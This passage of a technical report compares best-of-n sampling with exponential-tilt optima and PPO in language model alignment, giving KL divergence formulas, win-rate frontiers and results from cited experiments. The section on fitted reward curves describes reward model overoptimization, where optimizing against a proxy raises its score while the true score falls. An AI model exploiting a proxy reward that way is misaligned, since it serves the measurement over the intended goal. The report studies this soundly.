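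Researchers have often used the formula to calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n, while measuring its win rate or average reward directly. Beirami and colleagues list several such studies, including the one by Gao and colleagues on reward model overoptimization. If the formula overstates the KL divergence, the published curves for best-of-n are too far to the right and understate its performance at a given KL divergence.

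The error can make another method look better than best-of-n when it isn't. Suppose someone trains a policy on the two-answer model and measures its KL divergence correctly. At 0.636 nats, the policy can win 74.5% of the time. Best-of-4 wins 71.9%, and the formula also gives it a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, so the trained policy appears to lead by 2.6 points. The actual KL divergence of best-of-4 is 0.459 nats, which puts it on the same curve as the trained policy.

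Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate, which uses the probability ε that the reference model gives to the returned answer:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big] + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

This estimate treats the returned answer as the best one available, giving it a stretch of width ε at the top of the range, and applies the continuous formula to everything below it. Here ε is the answer's probability under the language model, which is the product of its token probabilities. For best-of-4 in the two-answer model, the estimate is 0.499 nats, the true value is 0.459, and the formula gives 0.636. The estimate never exceeds the formula. Its average also stayed at or above the true KL divergence in tens of thousands of random tests, though Beirami and colleagues have no proof that this always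 holds.

More recent theoretical papers use the correction. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, for example, uses log n − (n − 1)/n only as an upper bound on the KL divergence.

### With two possible scores, best-of-n is exactly optimal

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the reference model is right with probability p. Best-of-n gives a right answer unless all n draws are wrong, so its success rate is

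$$\mu = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

When several draws are right, best-of-n picks one of them at random, though returning the first would work equally well. The right answers therefore keep their relative proportions, as do the wrong ones. If p is the probability that a single draw is right and μ is the probability that best-of-n returns a right answer, best-of-n multiplies the probability of every right answer by μ/p and of every wrong answer by (1 − μ)/(1 − p).

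An exponential tilt does the same thing, since with two scores it has only two factors to apply. Each best-of-n policy is thus an exponential tilt, and its KL divergence is

$$\mu\log\frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that this is the smallest KL divergence at which any policy can reach success rate μ, and that a higher success rate always requires a larger divergence. The win rate, 1/2 + (μ − p)/2, rises linearly with the success rate. Sriraman and Block also note that expected reward and win rate are equivalent, up to a constant factor, when rewards are binary. Best-of-n is therefore exactly on the frontier for every n.

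If a model solves a maths problem 30% of the time, best-of-4 solves it 76% of the time. Best-of-4 then has a KL divergence of 0.449 nats from the model and a win rate of 73.0% against it, the highest possible at that KL divergence.

Random tie-breaking is essential because a program that always returned the shortest right answer would change the proportions of the right answers, which adds KL divergence without adding wins.

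The threshold policy is also on the frontier here, though it is well below the frontier in the continuous case. As n grows, best-of-n approaches sampling until an answer is right. Dymetman proves that, of all policies that are always right, this policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

### With three or more scores, a small gap returns

Beirami and colleagues also work through an example in which the model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. If ties count as half, the answers' ranks are 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. The paper gives 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which do not follow from its definition. The table compares best-of-2 with the exponential tilt that has the same KL divergence, 0.145 nats.

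| Answer | Rank | Reference model | Best-of-2 | Optimal tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.15 | 30% | 9% | 11.6% |
| Middle | 0.60 | 60% | 72% | 64.5% |
| Best | 0.95 | 10% | 19% | 23.9% |
| Win rate | | 50% | 62.6% | 63.2% |

As in the continuous case, best-of-2 avoids the worst answer too strongly and returns the best one too rarely. Its win rate is 0.55 percentage points below the highest possible at the same KL divergence, and this gap grows to about 0.8 points for n = 3 and n = 4. The threshold policy does much worse. If it rejects only the worst answer, it has a KL divergence of 0.357 nats and wins 65% of the time, while the highest possible win rate at that divergence is 70.2%.

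The gap between best-of-n and the optimal tilt can slightly exceed one percentage point when the set of answers is finite. For example, a model with one standard reply and a few better and worse alternatives might give five answers with probabilities of 6%, 6%, 76%, 6% and 6%, from worst to best. Best-of-2 then wins 59.3% of the time at 0.114 nats, and the optimal tilt wins 60.4% at the same divergence, a difference of 1.08 points. The one-point limit therefore applies to the continuous case and is a good approximation elsewhere.

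The best way to divide KL divergence among prompts also changes. With a continuum of answers, every prompt has the same frontier, so it is best to have the same KL divergence on each. Prompts with few answers have lower frontiers, and it is then best to equalize the slopes, so that a little more KL divergence would raise the win rate equally on every prompt. Best-of-n with a fixed n nearly equalizes them. At n = 2 the slope is 1/2.20 in the two-answer model and 1/2.29 at the matching point of the continuous frontier. On an even mix of two-answer and open-ended prompts, best-of-2 wins 64.6% of the time on average, less than half a percentage point below the highest possible.

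### Can best-of-n beat its own continuous curve?

Repeated answers lower both the KL divergence and the win rate of best-of-n, which moves its point on the plot to the left and down. Beirami and colleagues conjectured that the point never ends up above the continuous curve. In terms of the win rate τ, they write that curve as

$$D = \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} + \frac{1}{\tau} - 2,$$

which is what remains after eliminating n from the two continuous formulas. The two-answer model fits the conjecture, since best-of-2 wins 62.5% of the time at 0.131 nats and the curve needs only 0.111 nats for the same win rate.

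No one seems to have published a proof or refutation of the conjectured curve, but a model with four answers refutes it. The answers have different scores, and their probabilities from worst to best are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, which gives a win rate of 65.2% at a KL divergence of 0.1592 nats. On the conjectured curve, that win rate requires 0.1616 nats, so best-of-2 is above the curve.

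In the continuous case, best-of-2 wastes some of its KL divergence on preferring bad answers to terrible ones. Here the bottom 40% is a single answer, so best-of-2 can't make that distinction and has a lower KL divergence.

The continuous frontier, which is slightly higher than the conjectured curve, bounds every finite case. Any policy on a finite set of answers can be turned into a density on the interval from 0 to 1 by spreading each answer's probability evenly over its stretch of ranks. This leaves the win rate and the KL divergence unchanged, so the continuous proof applies. At 0.1592 nats, the win rate is 66.0% on the frontier, 65.2% for best-of-2 in the four-answer model, and 65.1% on the conjectured curve. The conjectured curve is less than one percentage point below the frontier everywhere, so best-of-n can never exceed the conjectured curve by a full percentage point.

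## Does the result hold for expected reward, noisy judges or a stronger opponent?

The one-point result applies to win rate against the reference model, as decided by a judge who always picks the answer with the higher reward. Studies often measure average reward instead, use judges who make mistakes, or compare against a stronger model such as GPT-4. On these measures, best-of-n can be far from optimal, even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly.

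The same argument covers all three changes. Each measure averages some value v(y) over a policy's answers, so the best policy at a given KL divergence is again an exponential tilt, with the factor e^(c v(y)). For win rate, v is the reward rank, and for expected reward, it is the reward itself. With a noisy judge, v is the chance that the judge prefers y to a fresh reference answer, and with another opponent, it is the chance that y beats that opponent. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it remains the same policy in every case, but the optimal policy changes. The shortfall of best-of-n is still its KL divergence from the optimal policy, divided by c.

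The figures below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named. These calculations assume a continuum of answers, except in examples that list each answer.

### Expected reward when scores follow a normal distribution

Suppose that the reference model's rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from their mean. Multiplying the density, which is proportional to e^(−r²/2), by e^(λr) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same spread and mean λ. The KL divergence between the two is λ²/2. The highest possible gain in average reward is therefore

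$$\lambda = \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

standard deviations. Best-of-n gains the expected maximum of n normal draws, which is smaller. The last two columns of the table compare the same two policies on win rate.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain, best-of-n | Highest possible gain | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, reward optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.846 | 0.929 | 75.0% | 74.4% |
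| 4 | 0.636 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 1.424 | 1.552 | 88.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 94.1% | 91.2% |

Best-of-n gains 8 to 9% less reward than is possible at the same KL divergence. The shortfall shrinks slowly, to 6.7% at n = 100 and 5.7% at n = 1,000. Equivalently, best-of-n uses about a fifth more KL divergence than it needs for the same gain.

At equal KL divergence, however, best-of-n has a higher win rate than the reward optimum when n is at least 3. The reward optimum beats the reference model with probability Φ(√KL), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Compared with best-of-8 at equal KL divergence, a training run that solved the KL-regularized objective perfectly would have a win rate 2.5 percentage points lower and an average reward 9% higher.

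The two policies differ at both ends of the reward range. At the KL divergence of best-of-8, the reward optimum makes an answer three standard deviations above the mean 32 times as likely as it is under the reference model, while best-of-8 can't make any answer more than 8 times as likely. In exchange, the reward optimum returns more mediocre answers, and 6% of its answers fall below the reference model's median, compared with 0.4% for best-of-8. That trade is worthwhile for average reward, because one answer with very high reward can make up for several mediocre ones, but not for win rate, because an answer at the 99.9th percentile wins hardly more often than one at the 99th.

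The loss grows when rewards vary more on some prompts than on others, because best-of-n has the same KL divergence on every prompt. On an even mix of prompts with reward standard deviations of 1 and 3, best-of-4 raises expected reward by 2.06 on average, 18% less than the 2.52 possible at the same average KL divergence.

### How the shape of the reward distribution matters

The square-root law holds as an upper limit well beyond the normal case. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that no policy can gain more than √(2σ² KL) in average reward if the reference model's rewards are sub-Gaussian. This condition says that their upper and lower tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², or formally that the average of e^(λ(r − mean)) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. The proof takes two lines.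 A KL divergence from the tilt can't be negative, so any policy that gains G in average reward satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\ge\; \lambda G - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda(r-\text{mean})}\big] \;\ge\; \lambda G - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2 .$$

Setting λ = G/σ² makes the right-hand side G²/(2σ²), and rearranging gives the limit. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm can't exceed this limit, and that only a reference model whose rewards have fatter tails could raise it. Gao and colleagues had found in experiments that reward grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

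Best-of-n falls further short of the highest possible gain, though, when the reward distribution has fatter tails. The next table gives the shortfall as a share of that gain for four shapes of reward distribution.

| Reference model's rewards | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximum, with an exponential tail below it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Normal | 9% | 9% | 8% |
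| A minimum, with an exponential tail above it | 34% | 32% | 30% |

The first row is the case, met earlier, of a reward that is a multiple of the log rank plus a constant. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that no other continuous case exists: best-of-n and the reward optimum coincide if and only if the rewards have a maximum b and

$$P(r \le \ell) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta\,(\ell-b)}{n-1}\Big) \quad \text{for } \ell \le b,$$

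where β is the constant in the tilt e^(βr). The distance below the maximum then follows an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)/β. A safety score that rates most answers as fine and a few as terrible has roughly this shape. A score for jokes, where most are flat and a few are very funny, looks more like the last row.

The two policies still nearly match when the set of answers is finite but large. For d equally likely answers with rewards of this form, the same paper finds that the KL divergence between the policies is about n/(8(n − 2)d²) when n is at least 4. With 100 answers and n = 10, that is less than 0.00002 nats.

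At the other extreme, the reward frontier does not exist. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls like exp(−t^θ). When θ is below 1, the tail is heavier than exponential, and limiting KL divergence no longer limits average reward. For example, take θ = 1/2 and a policy that copies the reference model except that, with probability 0.000193, it gives an answer scoring above a million. The reference model gives such answers with probability e^(−1000), so the exception adds at most 0.000193 × 1000 = 0.193 nats of KL divergence. It also adds 193 to the average reward. Raising the threshold to a hundred million and cutting the probability tenfold keeps the KL divergence within the same 0.193 nats and adds 1,930 to the average reward.

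Best-of-2 has the same KL divergence and raises the average reward by 1.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected maximum of n draws grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), which is (log n)^2 for θ = 1/2. Best-of-n therefore falls infinitely short of the optimum here, but few people would want that optimum, because all its gain in reward comes from answers too rare to appear in practice.

### Soft best-of-n

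Best-of-n can also fall well short of the reward frontier when there are only a few possible answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The table compares best-of-8 with the reward optimum at the same KL divergence, 1.02 nats.

| | Reference model | Best-of-8 | Reward optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst answer | 75% | 10% | 30% |
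| Middle answer | 20% | 56% | 15% |
| Best answer | 5% | 34% | 56% |
| Average reward | 0.086 | 0.370 | 0.486 |
| Win rate | 50% | 84.5% | 77.9% |

Best-of-8 uses much of its KL divergence to replace the worst answer with the middle one, which adds little reward, so it gains 29% less reward than the optimum. Its win rate is over six points higher than the optimum's because the middle answer beats the worst one no matter how small the difference in score.

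The paper proposes soft best-of-n as a remedy. The method draws n answers and then picks one at random, choosing answer i with probability proportional to e^(r_i/λ). As the temperature λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and for very large λ it returns one of the draws without regard to reward, which reproduces the reference model. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the method converges to the exponential tilt of the raw reward, with

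$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{tilt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{soft}}) \le \log\!\Big(1+\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\Big).$$

CV is the standard deviation of e^(r/λ) divided by its mean, both taken under the reference model. The divergence shrinks like 1/n, and the paper proves that this rate can't be improved in general.

Soft best-of-n can trace the whole reward frontier, but it needs more draws. In the three-answer example, the temperature that matches the optimum is 0.24, CV² is 5.4, and the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 nats with about 540 draws. Some of the extra draws are unavoidable. Eight draws miss the best answer 66% of the time, so no rule for choosing among them can return it more than 34% of the time. The optimum returns it 56% of the time, and matching that takes at least 16 draws.

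Unlike best-of-n, the method depends on the size of the scores, and multiplying them all by ten makes it more aggressive. There is reason to prefer it only if one trusts the sizes of the scores and not just their order. Khalaf and colleagues add the practical objection that users must choose two settings, n and λ, instead of one.

### Long answers and very large n

Some theoretical work seems to show that best-of-n is nearly optimal for expected reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) considers answers of m tokens, where the model draws each token independently from the same distribution and the reward is a sum over tokens. It compares best-of-n with the policy that has the highest expected reward within a KL budget of mδ nats, setting n = e^(mδ) so that log n equals the budget. As m grows, the KL divergence between the two policies, divided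 by m, goes to zero.

The proof first shows that the best answer among e^(mδ) draws almost certainly has token frequencies close to those of the optimal policy. Best-of-n and the optimal policy therefore have the same reward per token in the limit. A small shortfall in reward implies a small KL divergence from the optimal policy, so best-of-n must also be close to it.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to models in which each token depends on the few before it, as long as the reward is a sum over neighbouring positions. This removes the least realistic assumption, that a language model draws its tokens independently. The result still doesn't cover a reward model that scores the answer as a whole.

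Both theorems are weak for best-of-n as people use it. They require n to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, an answer of 500 tokens would need e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10²¹. Closeness per token also allows the total divergence to grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the answer's length. If n stays fixed, closeness per token is uninformative, because even the unaltered reference model is then close to the optimum by that measure.

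With n fixed, the same assumptions imply a lasting shortfall. The reward is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal distribution as answers get longer. Best-of-8 then misses 8% of the possible gain however long the answer is, and only a larger n reduces that share.

Mroueh bounds the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum for finite n, but the bound can be too loose to use. For rewards spread uniformly over an interval of length 1, with n = 8 and a budget of log 8, the bound is about 27 billion nats, while the true value is 0.54.

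Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests outside their assumptions, and the results look much better for best-of-n. For randomly generated models with more than 1,000 possible answers, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reward optimum never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten answers, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The choice of reward may explain the first result. They set an answer's reward to the logarithm of its probability under a second, randomly generated distribution. If that distribution comes from drawing uniform random numbers and rescaling them to add up to one, the rewards are logarithms of uniform numbers plus a constant, which is the one shape for which best-of-n is exactly optimal. Tests with normally distributed rewards would have shown the gap.

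*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows why n must be huge when the reward is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over all m tokens. The averages of long answers cluster tightly around their mean, so raising the average by ε takes on the order of e^(2mε²) draws. For 500 tokens and a rise of 0.1, that is e^10, or about 22,000. The limit on sub-Gaussian rewards gives the same exponent for every method, since the averages have σ² of at most 1/(4m) and a gain of ε then requires at least 2mε² nats. Any policy that gains 0.1 on 500-token answers must therefore move at least 10 nats from the reference model, though a trained policy can do so without drawing 22,000 answers each time.

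### Judges who sometimes prefer the worse answer

People don't always choose the better of two answers, and neither do the models that stand in for them. Suppose that a judge prefers y to y′ with probability P(y ≻ y′). The value of an answer is then its expected win probability,

$$s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

and the optimal policy tilts by s instead of by rank.

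In the simplest kind of noise, the judge picks the worse answer in a fixed share e of all comparisons, whatever the answers. Then s = e + (1 − 2e)u. Because this is linear in the rank u, the optimal policies stay the same, and every gap between two win rates is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.2, best-of-8 wins 73.3% instead of 88.9%, and its distance from the frontier falls from 0.08 to 0.05 percentage points.

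Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge makes more mistakes when two answers have similar scores. The effect depends on how far apart the scores of the reference model's answers are. If they usually differ by many points, the judge almost always picks the better answer, and s nearly equals the rank. If they differ by much less than one point, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so s is close to 1/2 plus a quarter of the answer's lead over the average reward. Maximizing win rate is then almost the same as maximizing reward, and best-of-n misses the same share of the possible gain, 8 to 9% for normally distributed scores.

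Realistic cases lie in between. If scores follow a logistic distribution with scale 1 (a standard deviation of 1.8 points), a Bradley-Terry judge picks the better of two reference answers 81% of the time. In this case s has an exact formula, and s rises more slowly than the rank in the middle and faster near both ends. An answer of rank 0.6 wins 56.7% of its comparisons, one of rank 0.9 wins 81.6%, and one of rank 0.99 wins 96.3%. With this judge, best-of-2 wins 63.3% of the time, compared with a maximum of 64.2% at the same KL divergence, and best-of-8 wins 82.4%, compared with a maximum of 83.0%.

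The gap at n = 2 is about the same as with a perfect judge. At n = 8 it is 0.6 percentage points, about eight times as large, because a noisy judge gives more credit for outstanding answers and best-of-8 can't favour those strongly enough. Best-of-n is still within one point of the optimum in this example.

Real preferences may not follow Bradley-Terry. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real preferences can even be cyclic, with C preferred to A. The expected win probability s is still a single number for each answer, so the optimal tilt exists without any underlying reward. Best-of-n should then rank answers by s. If a reward model orders them differently, its ranking contains errors of the kind examined in a later section.

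### A stronger opponent

Best-of-n can be very far from optimal if the opponent's answers are much better than most of what the reference model writes. AlpacaEval, which Sriraman and Block mention, is one benchmark with a strong fixed opponent.

As an extreme case, suppose the opponent's answer always sits at the 99th percentile of the reference model's answers and the judge makes no mistakes. An answer then wins only if it is in the top 1%. Best-of-8 wins when at least one of its eight draws is in the top 1%, which happens 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of the time.

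Since only two outcomes are possible, the earlier formula for right and wrong answers, with p = 0.01, gives the least KL divergence for each win rate. At the KL divergence of best-of-8, the highest possible win rate is about 41%.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Wins against the reference model | Wins against the strong opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Optimum against the reference model | 1.20 | 89.0% | 8.7% |
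| Optimum against the strong opponent | 1.20 | 69.8% | 40.7% |
| Least KL that matches best-of-8 against the strong opponent | 0.09 | 53.4% | 7.7% |

A policy can thus reach the same 7.7% with a thirteenth of best-of-8's KL divergence. The rest of best-of-8's divergence comes from replacing poor answers with good ones that still lose. The optimal policy against the reference model does hardly better than best-of-8 here, so the inefficiency comes from optimizing against the wrong opponent, and randomizing the number of draws would not fix it.

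Best-of-n with random tie-breaking lies exactly on the frontier when the reward has only two values, such as 1 for an answer that beats the opponent and 0 for any other. With this reward, best-of-52 wins 40.7% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.20 nats. Ranking the 52 draws by quality wins equally often, but its KL divergence is 2.97 nats because it also selects the best of the winning answers, or the best of the losing answers if none win.

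Best-of-n stays closer to the optimum when the opponent is less extreme. If the opponent is best-of-4 from the same reference model, best-of-8 wins 8/12, or 66.7%, of the time, because it makes eight of the twelve draws. The optimal policy tilts by u⁴, the chance that an answer of rank u beats four fresh draws, and wins 69.5% at the same KL divergence. The gap is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.08 against the reference model.

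Sriraman and Block show that their results in favour of best-of-n carry over to other opponents if the opponent's density ratio to the reference model is bounded. The ratio is at most 4 for a best-of-4 opponent, but it is unbounded for an opponent fixed at the 99th percentile. Sriraman and Block also define "optimal" differently, by how many samples a method needs to come close to a good comparison policy, with no limit on KL divergence. Best-of-n can therefore be optimal in their sense and still fall several points short of the frontier.

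The choice of opponent matters because of the KL budget. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under Bradley-Terry and without a budget, the policy that always gives the best answer has the highest win rate against every opponent. Under a budget, a policy can make only some of the possible improvements, and the opponent determines which ones turn losses into wins. A trained model's win rate against GPT-4 can therefore be several points higher than best-of-n's at equal KL divergence without contradicting the one-point result, which limits only the win rate against the model's own reference model.

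## How do the measured curves of best-of-n and PPO compare?

At equal KL divergence, best-of-n scores higher than PPO in the best-known experiments that plot both methods. However, PPO can move much further from the reference model, and with a good enough reward model it reaches a higher average reward. Most of these plots show average reward rather than win rate. Because PPO maximizes average reward, perfectly trained PPO would score higher than best-of-n at equal KL divergence on such a plot, the opposite of the measured order. If scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-n would gain up to about 9% less reward than perfectly trained PPO.

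### Human preferences without a KL axis

In *WebGPT*, best-of-64 had a win rate of 68% against the starting model, and PPO had a win rate of 58% against the same model, as judged by humans. The starting model was the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based browser. Both methods used the same reward model, and PPO training included a KL penalty at every token.

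By the formula, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, but the comparison doesn't include PPO's, so these two win rates can't show which method wins more often at equal KL divergence.

*WebGPT* suggests several reasons for the gap. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per question. It also visits many more websites and judges what it found afterwards, while a trained policy must choose its searches without knowing what they will turn up. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the starting model and from best-of-n, so it may have been more accurate on best-of-n's answers than on PPO's. Finally, unlike best-of-n, PPO needs careful tuning. The paper does not test these reasons separately, but it does report that best-of-n on top of the PPO-trained model was hardly better than best-of-n alone.

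### Fitted curves for reward

Gao and colleagues measured how reward model scores change with KL divergence under best-of-n and PPO. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

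As n increases, the proxy score can rise while the gold score falls. When given a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 instead of 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 instead of 0.48).

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed two simple formulas. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

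$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation. The values of α and β depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). The PPO formula probably fails near zero KL divergence, since its slope is infinite at zero.

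Both curves rise, peak and fall. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. PPO peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of its peak. If the two methods shared the same α and β, PPO would have the higher curve everywhere, because log d is always smaller than d. PPO's measured curve is lower because of the fitted values of α and β.

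Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The same two forms fit roughly, with a much smaller β for best-of-n. For both methods, the proxy score eventually grows about in proportion to d. The best-of-n curve bends slightly downward. If the scores were normally distributed, it would bend slightly upward, with the gain per unit of d rising from 1.28 standard deviations at n = 2 to 1.33 at n = 1,000. The proxies' scores therefore probably had a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution.

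PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and far more before the score began to fall. Plotting gold score against proxy score removes most of this difference. PPO at first has a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but it reaches a higher peak. In these experiments, PPO would therefore have been the better choice for someone who wanted the highest gold score regardless of KL divergence.

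Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much two different methods have optimized. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. So a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy that are both 5 nats from the initial policy may not be equally close to over-optimization. Comparing the rewards that the two methods achieve within a KL budget still makes sense if low KL divergence is valuable in itself.

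The PPO formula also describes some win rates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with human-written ones. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

### A reward without errors

Mistakes in the reward model can't explain every case in which best-of-n beats PPO. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment whose reward was the logarithm of an answer's length, which a program can measure exactly. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the reference model and Reddit conversations as prompts. They trained PPO several times with different penalties and learning rates. They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n with the formula, estimated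 PPO's from the average log density ratio of its own answers, and considered only values below 10 nats.

Best-of-n gave longer answers than PPO at equal KL divergence. PPO maximized average log length, while the plot shows average length. This mismatch doesn't explain the result, because if lengths are log-normal, the exact optimum of PPO's objective still gives longer answers on average than best-of-n at the same KL divergence.

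The paper's own method, controlled decoding, also did better than PPO. It trains a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, and makes tokens with a higher predicted reward more likely. A blockwise version draws several continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and repeats. With 6 continuations per block, this version matched the length and KL divergence of best-of-50.

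In a second experiment, the reward model scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and the larger PaLM 2-L compared the answers with the reference model's. In the plot of win rate, the blockwise method was far above PPO, and best-of-n was higher still.

Mudgal and colleagues attribute best-of-n's lead over PPO to the fact that best-of-n is almost optimal for the KL-regularized objective, which Yang and colleagues proved. This is at most a partial explanation, because if best-of-n is close to the optimum, well-trained PPO should be close to it too, and the two curves should nearly coincide.

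### Where PPO reaches a higher reward

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several penalty strengths, which they describe as training roughly to convergence. Other studies trace a curve by recording reward and KL divergence during a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that points on such a curve may be under-trained, so longer training could produce a policy with higher reward at the same KL divergence.

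The experiments used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing helpful dialogues, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with their source. The reward models were three sizes of T5, an older Google language model. For each task, a larger T5 model trained on the same data scored the outputs. The table gives this evaluator's average scores on the first two tasks when a single reward model guided the optimization, with n = 64 for the Reddit summaries and n = 32 for the dialogues. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the evaluator scored best-of-n's answer above the reference model's.

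| Task and reward model | Best-of-n, reward | PPO at its best penalty, reward | PPO at its weakest penalty, reward | Best-of-n, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | −0.24 | −0.40 | −1.78 | 68.5% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.28 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 79.2% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.59 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 85.3% |
| Dialogues, 220 million | 0.60 | 1.43 | −0.35 | 72.7% |
| Dialogues, 770 million | 0.73 | 1.83 | 1.51 | 75.9% |
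| Dialogues, 3 billion | 0.81 | 2.32 | 2.25 | 77.9% |

At its best penalty, PPO has the higher reward in every row but the first. This is consistent with the earlier curves, because PPO also moved much further from the reference model. By the formula, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats and best-of-32 has 2.5. The tables list PPO's penalties but not its KL divergences, so they don't show which method gets more reward at equal KL divergence. They do show that moving further is risky when the reward model is small. On summaries, PPO with the smallest reward model did worse than best-of-64 at every penalty strength.

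PPO did worse when measured by win rate than by reward. The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models and may have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2-Large, which was not trained on those preferences. Under PaLM 2-Large, PPO's win rate fell at high KL divergence more often than its T5 scores did.

Both methods did better when the reward was the average score of five 3-billion-parameter models, each pretrained separately. On summaries, averaging raised best-of-64's win rate from 85.3% to 90.0% and PPO's highest reward from 1.73 to 2.37. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging can remove the models' independent errors but leaves the errors they share.

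### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer work tests other training algorithms but mostly doesn't compare them with best-of-n at equal KL divergence. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with more than a dozen alternatives in over 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The best methods included group relative policy optimization (GRPO) but not PPO. GRPO draws several answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, in place of PPO's value function.

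The ranking also includes "Best of N", which here means a model trained to copy best-of-n's answers. Each win rate was measured on 200 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points. The judge was right about 70% of the time. Without a KL axis, the ranking can't show whether GRPO has a higher win rate than PPO at the same KL divergence or just moved further from the reference model.

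In theory, GRPO should bring some improvement because, as first published, it also divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. This puts prompts on a similar scale, which should reduce the loss from using most of the KL divergence on prompts with widely spread scores.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) plots reward against KL divergence for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO, at four KL penalty strengths. A model trained to imitate best-of-n had a better curve than all four. The plot does not include best-of-n itself, and the two training methods differ in several ways.

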